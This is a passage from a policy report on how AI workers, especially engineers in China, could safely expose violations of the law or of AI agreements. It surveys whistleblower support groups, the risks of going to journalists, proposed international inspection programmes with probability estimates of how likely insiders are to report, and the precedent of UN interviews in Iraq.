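Investigators also had few suspects in the case of Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor. In May 2017 The Intercept showed officials a copy of a secret report to check that it was genuine. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out of the building. Six people had printed the report, and one of them, Winner, had used her work computer to email The Intercept about a podcast. The FBI arrested her before the story appeared, and a court sentenced her to more than five years in prison. The pages that The Intercept published also carried faint yellow dots that recorded when they had been printed. Printouts can therefore carry hidden data, although GlobaLeaks advises recipients to share them instead of files to avoid passing on such data.

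Investigators can identify a suspect without records. Ephrem Yalike-Ngonzo, a journalist in the Central African Republic, published articles for a Russian propaganda operation between 2019 and 2022. In February 2022 Russian soldiers wounded two young herders, and his Russian boss told him to write a false account of it. When another newspaper printed the truth, the Russians suspected him because he was one of the few people who knew it. They drove him to a forest and interrogated him. PPLAAF's *Ephrem Yalike-Ngonzo* dates his decision to become a whistleblower to that interrogation, so he was a suspect before he contacted the reporters who later told his story.

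### What support groups offer

AIWI runs Third Opinion, which lets people at frontier AI companies put questions to independent experts without disclosing anything confidential. A user submits a question through a GlobaLeaks site that is hosted in Germany and accessible only through Tor. AIWI helps reword the question, recruits suitable experts and passes on their answers, which can take several weeks. It deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity. In AIWI's example, a worker whose company doesn't publish its safety evaluations rewords the question to ask when laboratories in general should publish them. *Launching Third Opinion* stresses that the service only helps people judge whether a concern is well founded. Those who want to go further can ask AIWI to introduce them to a support organisation, and AIWI's *Contact Hub* says these organisations can consult AIWI's experts for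 technical advice.

This could suit an engineer in China who isn't sure whether a failed test matters, because no file has to leave the company. But the question still goes abroad, and Chinese prosecutors might treat a detailed question about an unreleased model as intelligence. A vaguer question is safer but gets a less useful answer. AIWI tells users to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question and to use a language model on their own computer to disguise their writing style.

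Third Opinion's entry questions concern frontier AI, not nationality, so an engineer in China could apply. However, AIWI has published no case from an authoritarian state. Its *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories* lists anonymous cases under American and European jurisdictions, and its *AI Companies*, a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, covers six developers, none Chinese.

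Psst tries to spare people from speaking out alone. Its Safe accepts encrypted pieces of information, which need not amount to a full story. Psst's lawyers can see each depositor's company and area of work, and if two deposits match, they contact the depositors separately, so neither learns who the other is. Whistleblowers need this kind of help. Mark MacGann, the source of the Uber Files, for example, waited many months in the hope that a colleague would go first, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

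Matching works best when many people use the Safe, but few engineers at a Chinese laboratory are likely to have heard of it. A security officer could also make a false deposit about a company and learn from a match that someone else there had a concern. Psst gives priority to technology workers and people in American government bodies. Its staff lawyers are American, and Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reported in August 2025 that Psst had a staff of five. Conversations with its lawyers are legally privileged, but a police officer in Shanghai who seizes a phone has no reason to respect that privilege.

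The Signals Network offers lawyers, psychological support, security advice, money and temporary safe houses, mostly to people who have dealt with the press. It leaves receiving disclosures to partner media, according to its *Tech Accountability Project* (2022). It works in the United States and internationally, but its *How we support whistleblowers* warns that nobody can count on its help in advance. Its executive director, Halgand-Mishra (2025), reported an annual budget of $1 million. The group supported 40 of the 151 people who asked for help in 2024, and 77 of the 443 who had asked by late 2025, so the share fell from about 26% to 17%. Its guides for technology workers cover only the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland.

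The Signals Network has helped at least one person from China, Anar Sabit, who had been detained in Xinjiang and so was a witness rather than an insider in the sense used here. She had already left China when the group helped her. Its *Whistleblower Protection* describes how it found her a safe place to stay within hours of hearing about her, then spent months helping her move to another country. The countries it lists as examples on its website do not include China or Russia.

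PPLAAF, the Platform to Protect Whistleblowers in Africa, has the most relevant experience, although none of its cases discussed here involved AI. It accepts sensitive material through GlobaLeaks and has offered telephone advice in English and French. Its mandate covers information that matters to African citizens, which might include information about some foreign technology. For example, a Geedge engineer who knew how Ethiopia used the company's filters could reasonably approach it.

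| Group | Whom it serves | Languages | Public cases from authoritarian states |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI | People working on frontier AI | English guidance | None |
| Psst | Technology workers and American government staff first | English guidance | None known |
| The Signals Network | Whistleblowers, mostly those dealing with the press | English guidance | A former detainee, after she left China |
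| PPLAAF | People with information that matters to African citizens | English and French | Several, including in Congo and the Central African Republic |

No group in the table advertises help in Chinese, Russian or Arabic. Volunteers have translated SecureDrop's interface into many languages, but this is of little use if nobody who receives the messages can read them.

### Two escapes from Central Africa

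In February 2018 Gradi Koko, the head of internal audit at a bank in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, advised its board to freeze accounts linked to Dan Gertler, a businessman under American sanctions. The bank's deputy general manager responded by warning Koko that he might be shot, according to PPLAAF's *Gradi Koko & Navy Malela*. Koko fled with his family within a week. In early 2019 he contacted PPLAAF on Facebook and offered it documents.

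PPLAAF then noticed that some of the documents dated from after Koko's escape, as the Mail & Guardian reported. His colleague Navy Malela was still at the bank, collecting them. If the bank had seen those dates while Malela was there, it could have worked out that someone inside was still taking documents. He left in February 2020, and the first reports appeared that July.

The retaliation continued after the two men left. In February 2021 the bank's lawyers announced that a court had sentenced both to death in their absence. PPLAAF seriously doubts that the judgment is genuine, while Human Rights Watch's *DR Congo* (2021) treats the sentences as real and calls on the authorities to quash them. Koko's father worked for the same bank in a town about 1,500 kilometres from the capital. In March 2021 the bank summoned him to its headquarters three times and pressed him to deny what his son had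 revealed.

Yalike-Ngonzo found it harder to get out. In February 2024 he was about to fly to France with his wife and son when police stopped him at the airport and took his passport. His family left without him. He crossed a river into Congo, where PPLAAF helped him hide for months until President Emmanuel Macron personally approved his entry to France.

His account appeared that November, and in May 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on his former boss. But France later rejected his asylum claim, and he appealed in July 2026, according to PPLAAF's *France* (2026). PPLAAF could hide him and lobby for him, but only a government could let him cross a border or stay. A support group abroad can do even less for an engineer stopped by an exit restriction at an airport in Shanghai, who may have no way to leave.

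### What journalists add

Journalists can check a disclosure and bring it to a large audience. The Transformer article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who worked on the Snowden files, says sources usually come to the press as a last resort, after complaining internally more than once, so their managers already have reason to suspect them of the leak.

Checking the story can also put the source at risk. Reporters need second witnesses, expert opinions and a reply from the accused, and each person they ask may learn something about the leak. Winner's case is a strong reason not to show the accused institution the original document. Reporters can often put the facts to a company without revealing which file they have, though this may make it easier for the company to deny everything.

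Delaying publication can give a source time to leave the country. Yalike-Ngonzo met reporters in 2022, but his account came out more than two years later, once he was in France. An editor may not be able to hold a warning about AI that long. If a laboratory plans to release a dangerous model in two weeks, the editor has to weigh the source's safety against the public's.

Editors can also remove names, dates and document numbers, or describe a file without publishing it, though this leaves outsiders with less to check, as with the Vulkan files. Sharing material with several outlets can help, because each can check it and a government can't suppress the story by pressuring just one. In April 2026, *Foreign Policy*, *Der Spiegel* and others covered the testimony of Zhang Yabo, a police officer who described torture and forced labour in Xinjiang, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's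 *The Uyghur Reader*.

Foreign newspapers also have local staff, whom the police can punish more easily than the editors. China doesn't let its citizens work as reporters for foreign media, only as assistants. In September 2004 *The New York Times* reported that the former president Jiang Zemin planned to give up his last major post. Officers soon detained Zhao Yan, a Chinese researcher in the newspaper's Beijing office, on suspicion of leaking state secrets. The newspaper said he had not supplied the information. In 2006 a court acquitted him of that charge but sentenced him to three years for fraud, which he denied.

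An engineer who contacts a foreign newspaper may therefore endanger someone they have never met. Editors can reduce this risk by keeping their staff in China away from the story, but those staff are often best able to judge whether a Chinese document is genuine.

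## A proposed international programme for AI whistleblowers

Support groups and newspapers have to reach an engineer in China without the government's consent. Some researchers propose getting that consent in advance. States that sign an agreement on AI would promise to let one another's inspectors hear from AI workers in private.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, describes such a programme in detail. It examines how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, such as a duty to test models for dangerous abilities before wide release. It proposes six largely independent methods. Three rely on hardware, such as security features in AI chips or sensors that measure a data centre's power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff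 interviews and spying.

Much of the verification hardware still needs years of development, but a whistleblower programme needs little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible and estimates that they would take less than a year to prepare.

The programme would cover only breaches of the agreement. An engineer could report a secret training run, but not a system for tracking dissidents unless the agreement banned it. Reports would go to the inspectors rather than the public.

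### How the visits would work

Baker and colleagues consider Tor and similar tools insufficient because they were not designed for people the state may be filming, or whose computers may contain a back door. They think employees would be safer talking to inspectors in person, in a building the inspectors have secured. Tor could still suit people the state watches less closely, such as some staff at suppliers.

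An engineer who visited the programme's office alone would attract suspicion, so the agreement would require companies to send many of their relevant employees there regularly. The office would be near the workplace, and visits would be short and all the same length. If most people left after ten minutes and one stayed for an hour, the company would know whom to question.

The company might leave the best-informed people off its list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with published papers and social media, test whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require, and check whether the team is a normal size. An impostor could also report the deception. Very large suppliers, such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has roughly 100,000 employees, would send only the most relevant staff.

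Engineers can't report a false declaration if they don't know what the company declared. Baker and colleagues suggest loading some of the company's declarations, such as its training code and how it divides computing power among projects, onto a personal computer. An employee would read the parts about their own work while a company representative and an inspector supervised. Neither supervisor could see the screen, so the inspector would not see the code and the company would not see which passages the employee studied. Inspectors could check that the company had made the same declaration elsewhere by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from the files that change if anyone alters them.

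Suppose an engineer has spent three months on a training run that used 8,000 chips, and the declaration lists 2,000. The engineer may never have suspected a violation, but can now tell the inspectors that the figure is wrong.

Governments will not agree to the programme if they expect inspectors to steal their companies' technology. The parties would therefore decide in advance what employees may disclose. Employees could describe a violation in general terms and explain where to look for evidence, but not hand over models, data or code. The parties could also agree on which questions inspectors may ask. Companies could then ask their staff whether an inspector had pressed them for trade secrets, but managers could easily also ask what the staff had told the inspector.

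China would also have to exempt these conversations from its law against supplying intelligence abroad.

### Rewards and asylum

Baker and colleagues suggest encouraging reports through training, a workplace culture that respects whistleblowers, financial rewards and asylum. Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty that results from their report, possibly more than the 10–30% that the American securities regulator pays. The reward should always be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise an employee and a company could stage a violation, pay the fine out of the reward and split the rest.

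A state that breaks an AI agreement may never pay a fine, so the parties would probably need to set up a fund to reward whistleblowers. Spending a reward could expose a whistleblower, which is a reason to pay it only after they have left the country.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more specific about how whistleblowers would leave their country. Its parties would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, issue safe-conduct travel documents and arrange secure transit. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty. These promises address the exit restrictions that could trap a Chinese engineer today. But they depend on the engineer's own government honouring the travel documents, and leaving would make the engineer an obvious suspect.

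### How many people have to know

The programme relies on secrets being hard to keep when many people know them. Suppose n people know of a violation, and each independently reports it with probability p. The chance that they all stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person who knows about a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it (p = 0.02, an invented value), the chance of at least one report is about 98% when 200 people know and about 18% when only ten do. Large secret projects are therefore hard to hide even when almost everyone is too frightened or too loyal to speak.

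Large AI projects employ many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But contributors don't necessarily know about a violation, because a government can compartmentalise the work so that each team sees only its own part. If 190 of the 200 people believe they are working on a permitted project, n falls to ten.

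Showing employees the declarations is meant to raise n again. If 40 of the 190 notice that a figure doesn't match their own work, 50 people have something to report, and the chance of at least one report rises from 18% to about 64%.

The number also depends on the type of violation. A hidden data centre involves engineers, builders, maintenance staff, and suppliers of chips and electricity, but a handful of people could falsify a safety test. The programme would therefore probably be better at exposing secret data centres than the kind of deception a safety engineer is most likely to discover.

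AI could reduce n further by taking over engineering work. Baker and colleagues expect some people would remain as managers, data centre workers and overseers of AI systems. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Someone could remove that training, but that person would also know about the violation.

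The formula assumes that people decide independently, which is unlikely under authoritarian rule. A threat to one engineer's family frightens the whole team, and a company can hire only people it considers loyal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government has frightened everyone into silence, and that otherwise each person reports with probability 0.04. The average is still 0.02, but the results are very different:

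| People who know | Chance of a report if they decide independently | Chance if there is a 50% risk that fear silences everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

If people share the same fear, the chance of a report cannot exceed 50%, however many of them know. More frequent visits might not help much either, because someone who was too frightened to speak in January will probably still be too frightened in April.

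### Why other researchers are more sceptical

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) considered a similar programme in *Verification for International AI Governance* and were much less optimistic about it. In one version they discuss, people who are guaranteed to know the relevant facts travel separately to a secure neutral site, and a whistleblower can stay permanently in a non-aligned country with their family. In another, a large group answers questions on a digital system over many days, and the system releases only anonymised results at the end.

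They argue that a government could still defeat either version. It could keep the violation secret from everyone in the programme, give the forbidden work only to loyal people, or privately threaten participants and their relatives. Inspecting a building can't prove that nobody has threatened an engineer's parents. Threats may work even if officials can't identify the whistleblower, because staff may believe the government has spies among the inspectors or would punish everyone who took part.

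A small group is easier for the government to keep silent and more dangerous for the whistleblower. If inspectors suddenly ask to see a hidden data centre that only ten people know about, officials have ten suspects, even if all the visits are identical.

Harack and colleagues also see a conflict between protecting secrets and getting useful information. In the most restrictive design, each person gives a single yes-or-no answer, and the system combines the answers before anyone sees them. This reveals almost nothing about the country's technology, but inspectors don't learn where to look. Baker and colleagues would let employees give leads, which are more useful but also more likely to reveal who supplied them.

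Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower programmes can help in fairly open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects. They have more confidence in monitoring computers. Baker and colleagues partly agree. They call the programme's effectiveness unclear and doubt that incentives would overcome a determined effort to keep a secret among loyal staff.

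The disagreement therefore matters most for private laboratories such as DeepSeek. These laboratories publish papers and recruit on the open market, but their leading staff need official permission to travel. A whistleblower programme might work at such a company while the government treats the company as an ordinary business. If the government moved the work to a military site, the sceptics would probably be right. Even then, the programme could slow the work, because the government could use only the engineers it trusted completely.

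### False and planted reports

Some reports will be wrong. Suppose 1,000 employees of a company that has done nothing wrong visit the inspectors in a year, and each has a 0.5% chance of making a mistaken or malicious accusation. Inspectors should then expect about five false reports from that company a year.

They could wait for a second report before acting. If each person who knows independently has a 2% chance of reporting, the chance of two or more reports is about 91% when 200 people know, but less than 2% when ten do. A better safeguard is to treat each report as a lead and look for other evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only for allegations that inspectors can independently confirm.

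Checking tips takes people and money. Beri and Baker note that the American securities regulator received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and paid awards to only 47 whistleblowers. Critics consider its team of 30–50 people far too small for the work.

Governments could also plant false reports. A loyal employee might describe an invented violation to waste inspectors' time and make them slower to believe the next person who reports one. The inspecting side could also invent an anonymous report as an excuse to enter a rival's laboratory. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, credible information about dangerous AI work would be enough to justify an inspection. Inspectors from a neutral body would have less reason to invent a report, and Baker and colleagues think governments may find such a body easier to trust.

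### Private interviews in Iraq

Arms inspectors have long interviewed scientists, but often not in private. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview facility staff only with representatives of the inspected state present. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also interviews nuclear personnel during ordinary inspections.

Iraq is the best-known test of private interviews. In November 2002 the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq let inspectors speak to anyone they chose without Iraqi officials in the room. The inspectors could also take people and their families abroad for interviews. UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles, while the IAEA handled nuclear questions.

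Few scientists agreed to talk on these terms. By 18 February 2003, Reuters reported, UNMOVIC had held only three private interviews without a tape recorder. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. The 17 people the IAEA interviewed at first insisted on having an Iraqi observer present, and later agreed to come alone but wanted a recording. Only two eventually spoke in private without a recording.

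The scientists may have wanted a recording to prove to their government that they had said nothing disloyal. Under Baker and colleagues' design, an innocent engineer would have no such proof either. This lack of proof protects whistleblowers if officials punish only people they can identify, but it endangers everyone if officials punish on suspicion.

The IAEA still found most of its interviews a significant help, and UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* describes sessions of two and a half to four hours with no Iraqi witness present. But the Iraqi government could find out who had attended. Inspectors asked for particular people, so there were no routine interviews to hide a whistleblower's visit.

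The Bush administration pressed UNMOVIC to encourage defections, and some American officials wanted inspectors to remove scientists by force, according to Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists*. Blix refused to "abduct anybody". No scientist left Iraq for an interview before the inspectors withdrew on 18 March, two days before the American-led invasion.

PBS reports that inspectors searched hundreds of sites before the invasion and found no active weapons programmes or stockpiles. Scientists who said the stockpiles were gone were therefore telling the truth. But outsiders could not tell whether the scientists were being truthful or speaking out of fear, so the interviews did little to reassure governments that already suspected Iraq of hiding weapons. Interviews with staff at a company that is keeping to an AI agreement could fail to reassure outsiders for the same reason.

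Some of the people who accused Iraq were wrong. According to the IAEA, Blix later complained that the American and British governments had not been sceptical enough about defectors who wanted a change of regime. An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States used his story to argue for war, and in 2011 he admitted inventing it.

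Protection also has to last. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995 and spoke to UN inspectors. He went home after the government promised him a pardon, and was dead within days of returning. WORLD's *Winning the War, Losing the Debate* puts his death six months after his meeting with the inspectors.

Governments have their own reasons to fear such interviews. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that the United States had used an earlier UN inspection team to spy on Iraq. Iran refused to let the IAEA interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who Western governments believed had led its past nuclear weapons work. Assassins killed him in 2020. Interviews did not cause his death, but a government could reasonably worry that a list of its most important AI engineers would help foreign spies choose targets.

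An AI agreement might work better than the arrangements in Iraq, which the Security Council imposed under threat of war. Two countries that both wanted an agreement would each have something to lose by obstructing the other's inspectors. But the Iraqi case suggests that people who fear their government may refuse to speak to inspectors in private even when it has formally allowed them to.

### Whether any government has taken up the idea

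No government is publicly known to have adopted such a programme or proposed one in negotiations. The American bill on chip smuggling would reward informants abroad, but Congress would be acting without China's consent, and the bill does not provide for inspectors or private visits.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The American government calls the technology "super intelligence" in the documents, at Trump's insistence.

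In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to report serious incidents directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was already working. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

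News reports on the talks mention neither inspectors nor protection for whistleblowers. The incident channel is for governments, so an engineer who knew a company had hidden an accident would still have to tell their own government and hope it passed the information on. Inspectors could check a government's account against a private report, but the channel provides no way to do this.

Neither government seems close to accepting such inspections. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that after the September summit, Trump said the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up". Inspections would probably have to be mutual, so he would have to let foreign inspectors question American AI staff. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank,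 called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.
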